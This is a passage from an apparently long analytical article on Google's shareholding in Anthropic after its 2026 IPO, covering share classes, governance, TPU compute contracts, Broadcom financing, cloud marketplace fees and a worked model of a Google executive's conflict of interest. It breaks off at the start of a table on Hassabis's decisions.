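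Further batches follow over the next year. The first release was only for directors and officers other than the founders, and for current and former staff and consultants. Hassabis is not publicly known to belong to any of these groups. If he still had shares at the IPO under the standard lock-up, he probably could not sell any on the stock exchange until 15 December, and he might have to keep most of them well into 2027.

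Until a shareholder sells, the profit exists only on paper, and Anthropic's share price has been volatile. The shares fell to $73.85 in the week after the IPO, then recovered to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On the morning of 4 December they reached a record $124.17, but by 9:47 in New York they had fallen to $114.44, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). A $100,000 investment in the Series A would have been worth about $29 million at $73.85, $48 million at $124.17 and $45 million at $114.44, before tax.

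A very large shareholder might not get the quoted price for all their shares, because selling them quickly could push the price down. If Schmidt owns 1% of the existing shares, he has about 134 million, nearly a sixth of the number traded on the first day. A Series A investor who invested $100,000 would have about 390,000 shares, few enough to sell in a day without much effect on the market.

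## Google's shares in Anthropic

Google owned about 1.77 billion Anthropic shares at the IPO, roughly 4,500 times as many as $100,000 would have bought in the Series A. It had paid about $33 billion for them, including around $30 billion in 2026. At $83 a share they were worth $147 billion, but they carry almost no votes.

### How Google built its stake

Google's first purchase became public in February 2023, when the Financial Times reported that Google had invested about $300 million for roughly 10% of Anthropic. Bloomberg put the sum at almost $400 million, which better fits the $4.0 billion valuation in Forge's data, since 10% of that is $400 million.

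In October 2023, Anthropic confirmed that Google had agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, with $500 million upfront and the rest over time. The New York Times report *Inside Google's Investment in Anthropic* (2025) puts Google's total investment for 2023 at more than $2 billion. In January 2025, the Financial Times reported a further $1 billion investment by Google.

These sums total a little over $3 billion, a figure later supported by documents Anthropic had submitted in a US antitrust case against Google. The New York Times obtained the documents in March 2025. According to Data Center Dynamics, Google had invested more than $3 billion and owned 14% of Anthropic, a stake whose size had been secret until then. Google could own no more than 15%, and it had no voting rights, board seats or board observer rights.

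Google was due to invest another $750 million in September 2025 as convertible debt. The companies had agreed to this in 2023, according to WebJosh's copy of the New York Times report. Google's loans became shares. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) attributes part of Google's stake to converted notes, and by 30 September 2026 Amazon owned every Anthropic note still outstanding (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding it Up*, 2026).

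In April 2026, Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion more in Anthropic. It would pay $10 billion at first and up to $30 billion by 2030 if Anthropic met operational and financial milestones, according to 金融界's *谷歌(GOOGL.US)所持Anthropic股份估值飙升至1240亿美元 助推二季度利润首破千亿大关* (2026). Rijo found in the contracts filed with the prospectus that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets. Anthropic redacted the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to qualifying for the remaining money.

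| Date | Paid under the 2026 plan | Still available | Google's total investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026, after the first payment | $10 billion | $30 billion | About $13 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $20 billion | $20 billion | About $23 billion |
| 20 November 2026 | $30 billion | $10 billion | About $33 billion |

The payment between April and June is inferred from the fall in the remaining commitment, but Alphabet's accounts support it. In its second-quarter report, Alphabet (2026) gave the original cost of most of its shares in private companies as $47.6 billion, up from $28.4 billion at the end of 2025. Two payments of $10 billion to Anthropic would explain nearly all of that increase.

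Lichtenberg also puts Google's investment before the IPO at about $23 billion. If the $750 million loan came on top of the first $3 billion or so, the total would be closer to $24 billion. The difference is small compared with the sums paid in 2026.

Google owned 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 and 13.4% at the IPO, despite investing about $30 billion more in between. Anthropic issued shares to other investors and staff throughout that period, so Google's purchases mostly offset dilution.

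### The private sale at the IPO

Google invested its last $10 billion by buying shares directly from Anthropic at the IPO price. Anthropic's 2 November filing disclosed that Google had an option to do this but had not yet used it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). By 17 November the two companies had a purchase agreement.

Nvidia also bought $10 billion of shares in the $26 billion private sale. The other buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Five of the seven buyers already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, according to Zinner.

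Of the $26 billion, $12.5 billion came from existing commitments by Google and AMD. Google's $10 billion purchase reduced what Anthropic could later request under the April plan by the same amount. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and its $2.5 billion purchase counted towards that. Anthropic therefore got the $12.5 billion earlier than it otherwise might have, without having to meet the remaining conditions.

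The number of shares Google received depended on the price. At $74, the middle of the original range, $10 billion would have bought 135,135,135 shares. At $83, it bought about 120.5 million. This is one reason Google ended up with 13.4% of the company rather than the 13.7% projected in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The other is that Anthropic sold more shares to the public than it had planned.

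Google's percentage also depends on which shares are included in the total:

| Share count | Total shares | Google's percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing shares, before the underwriters' extra shares | About 13.2 billion | 13.4% |
| Existing shares, with the underwriters' extra shares | About 13.4 billion | 13.2% |
| Fully diluted | About 17.8 billion | 9.9% |

Amazon owned slightly more at the IPO, 14.6% by the first of these counts. Google's shares were worth about $147 billion at $83 each, $114 billion more than Google had paid. They were worth about $203 billion on the morning of 4 December, when the price was $114.44.

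The purchase agreement also included a clause to keep Google's ownership below a threshold. If buying all the shares would have put Google over the limit, it would have received fewer shares and provided the rest of the money through a "rollover note", according to EconoTimes. Anthropic would still have received the full $10 billion but would have owed part of it to Google.

Cape Fear Advisors give Google's ownership cap as 14.99%, which is probably the threshold in this clause. If a company has 1,000 shares and an investor with 145 of them buys 20 new ones, the investor would own 165 of 1,020 shares, or 16.2%. Under a 14.99% cap, the investor could buy only five, ending with 150 of 1,005, and the money for the other 15 would go into a note.

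Google did not come close to the limit in November. If the limit applies to all existing shares, Google could have bought about $20 billion more at the IPO price before reaching it. The clause could have mattered if the IPO had been much smaller or the price much lower.

### How the gain enters Alphabet's accounts

Unlike listed shares, private shares have no market price to look up at the end of each quarter. Alphabet therefore records most of its private shares at cost and adjusts the recorded value when it sees a transaction in the same or similar shares of the same company. It also writes them down if they lose value in other ways.

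For example, if Alphabet paid $10 for a share in a private company and that company later sold similar shares to another investor for $15, Alphabet would raise the value in its accounts to $15 and report a $5 gain. Accountants call this an unrealized gain because Alphabet would have sold nothing and received no cash.

Anthropic's Series H in May 2026 was a transaction of this kind. At the end of June, Alphabet valued the private shares it accounts for in this way at $124.3 billion, and it had revalued $87.9 billion of them during the quarter. It said they consisted primarily of an investment in "a private company". Cape Fear Advisors found that Alphabet did not name Anthropic in its 2026 filings. The company is clearly Anthropic, though, because Alphabet reported $20 billion of future funding for a private company through 2030, and Anthropic disclosed the same commitment from Google.

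The whole group of private investments was worth $124 billion, which headlines in July wrongly gave as the value of Google's Anthropic shares. Google had about 1.65 billion Anthropic shares before the November purchase. If it already had them all in June, they were worth about $97 billion at the Series H price of $58.90, roughly four fifths of the group's value.

The revaluation helped Alphabet reach a record quarterly profit of $112.1 billion. According to Fortune (2026), gains on shares of all kinds came to $99 billion before tax and $77.1 billion after tax, and accounted for $6.26 of Alphabet's $9.11 in earnings per share. More than two thirds of the profit therefore came from investments.

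How much of the gain came from Anthropic is less clear. A Fortune (2026) story of 23 July credited most of it to SpaceX, which Google also owned shares in and which had gone public in June. The previous day's Fortune article named both companies and called the split unclear, which is the safer reading. Alphabet reported gains of $77.5 billion on private shares and $21.4 billion on listed and other shares. Anthropic belongs in the private group, but part of SpaceX's gain may be there too, because SpaceX was private for most of the quarter.

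The same problem affects the $117 billion unrealized gain that Lichtenberg reported for Alphabet's "private stake". Before the IPO, a private valuation put Google's Anthropic shares at about $97 billion. Google had paid about $23 billion for them, so its gain was roughly $74 billion. The $117 billion figure probably includes gains on SpaceX from before it was listed.

Alphabet also has to account for its promise of future funding, which it treats as a derivative, a contract whose value depends on something else, here how well Anthropic does and how likely it is to meet the milestones. At the end of June, Alphabet valued this obligation at $457 million and recorded a loss of that size.

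In the third quarter, Alphabet had a net loss of $8.66 billion on its shares in other companies, and its net income fell to $26.47 billion even though revenue grew by 25%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Anthropic is unlikely to have caused the loss, because the last price used to account for its shares was still the Series H price. A fall in listed shares such as SpaceX is a better explanation.

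Now that Anthropic is listed, Alphabet will probably use the market price to value Google's holding in each quarterly report. Alphabet already values its SpaceX shares this way, including those it cannot yet sell. If Anthropic's shares ended December at $83, Google's older shares would have risen by $24.10 each since September, a gain of about $40 billion before tax. The shares it bought in November would show no gain. After that, each $1 change in the share price would change Alphabet's pre-tax profit by about $1.8 billion.

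### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, designed to separate ownership of the company from control over it.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, same as Class A |
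| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The co-founders' control comes from the single Class F share rather than their Class A shares. The Class F share always has 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. They could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the Class F share votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

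If most of the seven co-founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shareholders, so public investors could decide the result. The share disappears if fewer than three of the co-founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days.

Class F shares give the founders control of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through its single Class T share, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. The trust exists to make sure the company balances profit against its stated public mission.

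The trust had four trustees and one vacancy at the time of the October filing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The existing trustees choose new ones, so shareholders have no direct say in who chooses most of the board.

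loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described the board as it stood shortly before the IPO. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan and had one seat to fill. The post found nothing in the company's charter at that time that let other shareholders overrule the trust. They could convert its Class T stock into ordinary shares only with the trust's own consent. The trust's separate founding agreement could still contain a way to dissolve it.

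Class E shares give employees a vote on a few matters but no additional claim on profits. Rijo found in the contracts that an employee who leaves for a competitor loses these shares.

### What Google can and cannot do as a shareholder

Like any other shareholder, Google benefits when Anthropic does well and can sell its shares once any restrictions on them end. Shares it sells to an unaffiliated buyer become Class A shares, so the buyer gains votes that Google never had. A large sale would not weaken the founders, because all Class A shares together would still have only 49.9% of the general vote.

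Google cannot use its shares to elect or remove directors. The founders' company can decide who fills three board seats and the trust fills the other four, so outside investors control none. Google also cannot vote with other shareholders on ordinary business. By law, holders of non-voting stock can still vote in a few cases, such as on a charter change that specifically harms their class.

Voting shares would give Google little control. If all its stock became Class A, it would have about 19% of the Class A votes and 9% of the general vote. The founders could still outvote Google and every other shareholder combined. The Class F and Class T shares, rather than Google's lack of votes, prevent an outside takeover.

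Alphabet's accounts also suggest that Google has limited influence over Anthropic. Alphabet uses a separate accounting method for private companies over which it has "significant influence", but did not use it for its largest private investment. It also reported that it does not direct the activities that matter most to the performance of companies in this group. Accounting categories follow technical rules and depend partly on the type of share, so they cannot prove that Google has no influence in practice.

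A shareholder without votes can still have power through contracts. Google has a say in when Anthropic receives the last $10 billion, because Anthropic must meet agreed conditions first. Google also supplies much of Anthropic's computing power under separate contracts. Zinner noted that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, but that this is not evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

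Because its ownership is capped, Google can lend Anthropic more money but cannot greatly increase its minority stake unless Anthropic agrees to change the terms. Competition authorities have also examined the relationship, since a company can influence a rival without controlling it.

### Google's holding and Hassabis's reported stake

The table compares Google's holding at the IPO with the stake that the Financial Times reported.

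| | Hassabis's personal stake | Google's holding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Hassabis, according to unnamed sources | Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet |
| Timing | Early, but the date is unknown, as is whether he still owns shares | Investments first reported in February 2023; latest purchase in November 2026 |
| Size | Unknown | 1.77 billion shares, or 13.4%, worth about $147 billion at $83 each |
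| Votes | Probably one per share, if he still owns any (an inference) | Generally none |
| Disclosure | One newspaper report | Anthropic's prospectus and, without naming Anthropic, Alphabet's accounts |

The entry on Hassabis's votes is an inference from how Anthropic uses its share classes. Anthropic describes Class N holders as "primarily strategic business partners", so an individual who invested early would more likely have Class A shares. But Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, which is not a business partner. The inference could also be wrong if Anthropic wanted the head of a competing laboratory to have no vote, or if Hassabis invested through a fund that holds the shares and votes them itself.

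If the inference is right and he kept his shares, Hassabis could vote on matters on which Google cannot, but his votes would make no practical difference. An investor who put $100,000 into the Series A would have 390,000 Class A shares, or about 0.0025% of the general vote.

The share classes also partly explain the difference in disclosure. The 5% disclosure rule covers only voting stock, so it did not apply even to Google's 13.4%. Cape Fear Advisors made the same point about Anthropic's business partners generally. Anthropic published Google's percentage elsewhere in its filings, two days before trading began. Any Class A shares that Hassabis owns would count toward the 5% threshold, but 5% of that class is about 390 million shares, worth $32 billion at the IPO price.

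## Google as Anthropic's supplier and sales channel

Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for computing power between April 2026 and July 2033, more than three times what Google has paid for its Anthropic shares. Google also sells Claude to its cloud customers and keeps part of the price. These contracts give Google more influence over Anthropic's daily business than its non-voting shares do.

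### What Anthropic buys

Anthropic needs very large numbers of specialised chips to train Claude models and to answer customers' requests. Many AI companies rely on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs an alternative, the tensor processing unit (TPU), which it uses for Gemini and rents to other companies through Google Cloud.

In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would expand its use of Google's cloud to as many as one million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. It expected the expansion to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity into use in 2026. The industry often measures data centres by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic still described Amazon as its "primary training partner and cloud provider".

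In April 2026, Anthropic made a larger agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026) reported that the deal covers about 3.5 gigawatts of next-generation TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Google designs the TPUs, and Broadcom helps turn the designs into finished chips and supplies them to Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom also agreed to provide networking and other parts for Google's AI racks through 2031, and Anthropic's use of the new capacity depends on its continued commercial success.

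Anthropic rents some TPUs from Google Cloud and will lease others from Broadcom. Google has an interest in both arrangements because it designed the chips Broadcom will lease.

Anthropic bought so much mainly because its business was growing. When it announced the April deal, it said that its run-rate revenue, a recent period's sales converted to a yearly figure, had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes, citing the prospectus, reported that Anthropic also uses Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Using several kinds of chip makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier, though moving a large model from one kind to another takes engineering work.

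### The $121.3 billion minimum and the $200 billion report

Anthropic signed its current hosting contract with Google in March 2026 and amended it several times up to October, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The first public prospectus listed a minimum commitment of about $114.5 billion, which rose to $121.3 billion a week later, probably because of a late amendment. Anthropic has similar contracts with Amazon, for at least $110 billion, and Microsoft, for at least $44.9 billion.

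Anthropic owes this compute commitment "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less than the minimum, it must pay Google the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. Zinner (2026) explained in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to put things right, so it could not end the contract because demand for Claude fell.

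The minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year. In May, however, The Information had reported a commitment of $200 billion over five years, or $40 billion a year. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) repeated the claim, which came from one unnamed person. The Information calculated that Anthropic would account for more than 40% of Google's cloud backlog, the value of signed contracts that Google has not yet fulfilled.

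Some of the gap may come from other TPU deals. The prospectus and the press give several large figures for them:

| Sum | What it covers | Period | How firm it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $121.3 billion | Minimum spending with Google | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic owes it whether or not it uses the capacity |
| $125 billion to $150 billion | Estimated cost of further TPU capacity from Google and other providers | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery, pricing and deployment |
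| $125.2 billion | Lease of TPU capacity, with Broadcom as lessor | Five years, with deliveries from 2027 | Committed, though notes can cover part of the rent |
| $200 billion | The Information's figure for Google | Five years | One unnamed source |

Anthropic left the $125 billion to $150 billion estimate out of its table of contractual commitments. Adding the whole estimate to the Google minimum would give $246 billion to $271 billion, more than The Information reported, but not all of the estimated spending would go to Google. If Google received a little over half of it, Google's total would be about $200 billion. The Information's source could also have been describing Anthropic's expected spending, which may be well above the minimum.

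The second explanation is weaker because a backlog normally counts only what customers are bound to pay, which would exclude expected spending above the minimum. However, Google did not confirm the 40% share. If $200 billion was more than 40% of the backlog, the total was under $500 billion, and a commitment of $114.5 billion would have been roughly a quarter of it.

Zinner concluded that the prospectus neither confirms nor corrects the earlier figure, because the two may cover different agreements. The $121.3 billion is the better figure for what Anthropic must pay Google, but it is a minimum, and actual spending could be much higher.

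### How Broadcom's notes replace chip rent

Broadcom has agreed to finance part of Anthropic's TPU lease by accepting convertible notes in place of rent. The agreement took effect on 31 March 2026 and covers up to $42 billion, about a third of the $125.2 billion lease. It works as follows:

1. Broadcom delivers chips, and an Anthropic subsidiary owes it rent every quarter.
2. Anthropic can cover part of the rent by issuing a note to Broadcom. Rijo found that the contract forbids Broadcom from paying out any of the loan in cash, so Anthropic cannot spend it on anything else.
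3. The note carries interest of 9% a year. Anthropic does not pay the interest in cash each quarter but adds it to the amount it owes.
4. Anthropic later repays the larger sum, or the debt converts into Anthropic shares.

Suppose Anthropic covers $1 billion of rent with a note. Interest of 2.25% a quarter would raise the debt to about $1.09 billion after one year and $1.56 billion after five, a period chosen only for illustration. Notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of certain terms carry 3.25% a quarter (13% a year) instead, which would raise the five-year total to about $1.90 billion.

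The notes let Anthropic use the chips before it has to find all the money for them. Broadcom gets a customer but takes on the risk that Anthropic cannot pay. Anthropic has put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Certain defaults could make much of the remaining rent due at once and also limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it.

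Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its IPO. Other lenders have since joined in. In October, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described a new company that will borrow money, buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment, and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom will support the chips' value after the lease, up to the size of the safest part of the debt. If the chips lose value faster than expected, Broadcom could bear much of the loss.

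### Selling Claude through cloud marketplaces

A bank that already uses Google Cloud can buy Claude there without opening an account with Anthropic. The charges appear on its Google bill, and the bank may need fewer new contracts and security checks. Google collects the money, deducts a fee and sends Anthropic the rest. Amazon and Microsoft run similar cloud marketplaces, and Claude is available on all three.

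Marketplace sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $14.6 billion. The share was 11% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. News stories also give a figure of 48% for 2026, which covers only the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The two 2026 figures imply that marketplaces supplied roughly 40% of revenue in the third quarter, so direct sales were growing faster. Anthropic's totals cover all providers, and Google's share is not public.

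Anthropic's payments to these sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Lichtenberg cited. The increase alone was about a third of the roughly $7.8 billion in marketplace sales over those six months. That suggests a high average fee, although the payments may include other kinds of commission. Anthropic accepts the cost because the cloud companies already have contracts with many of the businesses it wants as customers.

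### What cloud partners can see and do

Selling Claude through Google's cloud also gives a competitor information about Anthropic's business. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". Google can presumably see which of its customers buy Claude, how much they use and when their use falls, which would help its salespeople sell Gemini. Because Google supplies computing power to Anthropic, it could also learn about Anthropic's operations, such as when Anthropic needs more chips. Anthropic warned that partners might use such knowledge in their own competing work.

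The other concern is chip supply. Google needs TPUs for Gemini, and when there are too few, it has to choose between its own researchers, Anthropic and other customers. Anthropic warned that providers might put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". A serious failure to deliver could release Anthropic from its minimum payments, which limits Google's freedom to do this. But a supplier can favour itself without breaking a contract, for instance by keeping the newest chips or deciding who gets spare capacity first.

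Anthropic described the conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". This warning shows that Anthropic's lawyers considered it possible that Google would misuse information or hold back chips. It is not evidence that Google has done either, because companies write such warnings broadly, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Anthropic similarly warned that Broadcom's decisions on prices and hardware could limit Anthropic's access to computing power.

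### Following $10 billion from Google and back

Google made its $10 billion investment of April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Some of that money could return to Google as payment for computing. Suppose Anthropic spends $4 billion of it on Google's TPUs, and the chips, buildings and electricity cost Google $3 billion:

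| Step | Google's cash | What Google records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google buys shares | Down $10 billion | Shares that cost $10 billion |
| Anthropic pays for computing | Up $4 billion | Cloud revenue of $4 billion |
| Google pays to supply it | Down $3 billion | Costs of $3 billion |
| Result | Down $9 billion | Shares, and an operating profit of $1 billion |

The $4 billion and $3 billion are invented. In this example, Google does not simply get its money back, because it has to provide something costly in return. But its investment helps pay for $4 billion of its own sales, and investors who look only at cloud revenue would miss that.

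Google's shares have been worth far more to it than the $1 billion profit in the example. If Google paid the February round's price of $25.91 a share, adjusted for the later split, the shares it bought for $10 billion were worth about $32 billion at the IPO price.

Nobody can trace particular dollars through Anthropic's bank accounts. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported that by the end of June the company had raised $141.1 billion in total and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. Customers' payments were therefore covering most of Anthropic's bills, and most of the money from investors was still unspent.

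According to Zinner, Anthropic's access to further money from Google under the spring agreement depends partly on conditions in Anthropic's computing contracts with other companies, as well as on the revenue targets. Anthropic said it had beaten those targets in the past.

### What Google gains and loses when Claude wins a customer

If a business moves $100 of monthly spending from Gemini to Claude, Google loses $100 of Gemini revenue but can recover part of it. If the business buys Claude through Google Cloud and the fee is 30%, Google keeps $30. Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If 40% of that goes to Google, Google receives another $23, for a total of $53. If the business buys directly from Anthropic, Google receives only the $23.

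The 30% and 40% are assumptions. The 40% is close to the ratio of Anthropic's average yearly minimum payment to Google to its recent spending on computing. Even the $23 might not be extra money, because if Anthropic is still below its minimum, Google will receive the same amount whether or not Claude gains the customer.

Google's share of Anthropic's profit adds little. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter was about 8% of revenue, so $100 of sales would yield about $8 of profit, and a 13.4% owner's share of that would be roughly $1. The sales could raise the value of Google's stake in Anthropic by much more, since investors pay for expected growth, but investors might also value Alphabet less for losing business to a rival.

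Google would usually still prefer that a customer choose Gemini over Claude. A business that uses Gemini gives Google feedback that helps improve it and may also buy Google's other software. The fees and computing contracts partly make up for losing a customer, and they give Google a reason not to drive Anthropic out of business. They also create competing interests within Google, because a manager who sells cloud capacity benefits when Claude grows, while the Gemini team may lose both customers and chips.

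### Inflated demand or ordinary supplier finance

Critics call such arrangements circular because a supplier invests in a customer, the customer orders from the supplier, and the orders make both companies look more valuable. Anthropic's growth adds to Google's cloud revenue, backlog and investment gains, and Google could lose all three together if Anthropic ran into trouble. The risk extends beyond Google, because Anthropic and OpenAI account for about half of the $2 trillion combined backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to the report that The Decoder summarised. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies.

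The worry has a precedent in the late 1990s, when makers of telephone equipment such as Lucent lent young network operators money to buy that equipment. Many operators failed, and the equipment makers lost both the loans and the future orders.

On the other view, this is ordinary supplier finance. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes. The seller knows what the product is worth and can often offer credit when banks are reluctant. Such a loan creates false demand only if the buyer has no real use for the product or no realistic way to pay for it. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, said of Broadcom's loan that Nvidia was using its own money to support chip sales and Broadcom had to follow.

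Anthropic's current accounts fit the second view better. In the third quarter it had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. In the first half of 2025 those costs were about twice its revenue. Some of the revenue comes from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which use Claude themselves, but much of it comes from businesses with no stake in Anthropic. The $33 billion Google has invested since 2023 would also cover only 27% of the contract's $121.3 billion minimum, so Anthropic must find most of the money elsewhere.

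Anthropic's computing costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. Its purchase and lease commitments to all suppliers totalled $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes reported that $213.8 billion of this was subject to cancellation rights or to conditions in related agreements. The rest equals about ten years of revenue at the same rate.

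Anthropic can pay its bills for now. Sean calculated that $69.8 billion would fall due in the 12 months after September, against $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. In November, Anthropic raised about $117 billion more, before fees, by selling new shares to the public and its business partners. Its ability to make later payments depends on sales continuing to grow quickly. Today's demand is real, but if sales don't keep growing quickly, some of the orders that suppliers now count on will prove too optimistic.

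### Why the contracts matter more than a small personal stake

Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $45 million a day, more than the $32 million that a $100,000 Series A investment was worth by the IPO. If Hassabis's reported stake, whatever its size, was an ordinary angel investment, it would not give him control over how many TPUs Anthropic receives, what Anthropic pays for them, or what fee Google charges on Claude.

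The contracts affect Anthropic's staff and customers every day. If chips arrived late, Anthropic could have to delay a new model or limit how much customers use Claude. A higher marketplace fee would reduce what Anthropic earns from each sale there.

Google depends less on the relationship than Anthropic does. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the minimum payments equal about 4% of Alphabet's yearly revenue. That is still enough to give any senior Google executive who makes decisions about AI a business reason to care how Anthropic does, whether or not they own shares in it.

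## How a personal stake in a rival could affect an executive

A Google executive who also owns Anthropic shares can profit from a decision that costs Google money. This can happen even if the personal stake is thousands of times smaller than Google's, because the executive keeps all the profit on it but, as an Alphabet shareholder, gets only a tiny fraction of the profit on Google's stake. No published evidence shows that Hassabis's reported stake influenced anything he did at Google. Outsiders cannot measure the strength of the incentive, since neither his Anthropic nor his Alphabet shareholding is public.

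### How a small stake changes the incentives

Suppose an executive owns a fraction *a* of Alphabet and a fraction *b* of Anthropic, while Google owns a fraction *s* of Anthropic. *G* is the profit from Google's own business and *A* is Anthropic's profit. Alphabet's shareholders have a claim on *G* and on Google's part of Anthropic's profit, *sA*, and the executive owns a fraction *a* of both. The personal stake adds *bA*:

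executive's gain = a(G + sA) + bA

Collecting the terms in *A* and dividing by *a* gives:

executive's gain ÷ a = G + (s + b/a)A

The expression in brackets is the weight of Anthropic's profit, relative to Google's, in the executive's finances. If the weight is 0.5, an extra dollar of profit at Anthropic is worth half as much to the executive as an extra dollar at Google. Without a personal stake, *b* is zero and the weight is *s*, the same as for any other Alphabet shareholder.

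A hypothetical executive might own 0.01% of Alphabet and 0.005% of Anthropic. Because Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, the executive's weight on Anthropic's gains, relative to gains in Alphabet's own business, is 0.134 + 0.005/0.01 = 0.634. The personal stake contributes 0.5 of that weight and Google's holding contributes 0.134, even though Google's holding is 2,680 times as large.

Suppose this executive can approve a deal that would cost Google $100 million and earn Anthropic $200 million. Google's share of Anthropic's gain is $26.8 million, so Alphabet loses $73.2 million overall. The executive loses $7,320 through Alphabet but makes $10,000 through Anthropic, a net gain of $2,680.

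In the table, the personal stake varies while the executive's Alphabet shareholding stays at 0.01%. The last column shows how much Anthropic would have to gain for the executive to break even on a decision that costs Google $1.

| Personal stake in Anthropic | Value at $83 a share | Weight on Anthropic's profit | Gain at Anthropic that offsets a $1 loss at Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 0.134 | $7.46 |
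| 0.001% | $11 million | 0.234 | $4.27 |
| 0.005% | $56 million | 0.634 | $1.58 |
| 0.01% | $111 million | 1.134 | $0.88 |

In the last row the weight is above 1, so the executive would rather see a dollar of profit go to Anthropic than to Google. The same would be true of an executive with equal sums in the two companies, because Alphabet is worth more and the same money therefore buys a larger percentage of Anthropic.

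An ordinary angel investor could hold a stake of this size. Someone who invested about $170,000 in Anthropic's Series A and kept every share would now own roughly 0.005% of the company's existing shares.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats executives as caring only about money. The head of an AI laboratory usually also wants its models to be the best, and their reputation and future pay depend on the models' success. For someone who has worked towards AGI for most of their career, a gain on a rival's shares might not make up for losing to that rival.

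The same gain also matters less to a wealthier executive, and few senior executives would risk their jobs for the $2,680 in the example. But share prices reflect many years of expected profit, so the gain can be much larger when a decision changes what investors think a company is worth. If the deal cut the value of Google's own business by $10 billion and raised Anthropic's by $20 billion, the executive in the example would gain $268,000.

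The formula also leaves out Google's chip rentals and marketplace fees. Because of these, Google gains more from Anthropic's growth than its 13.4% ownership implies, so a decision that seems to favour Anthropic may be good business for Google.

For Hassabis, both *a* and *b* are unknown. The weight would be close to 0.134 if he had a large Alphabet shareholding and a tiny Anthropic stake, and it is exactly 0.134 if he has sold his Anthropic shares.

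### Which decisions Hassabis controlled

A financial interest can distort only the decisions its owner makes or influences. The table lists some decisions where Google's interests could differ from those of an Anthropic shareholder.

| Decision | What an Anthropic shareholder might be tempted to do | Hassabis's role before August 2026 | His role since |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
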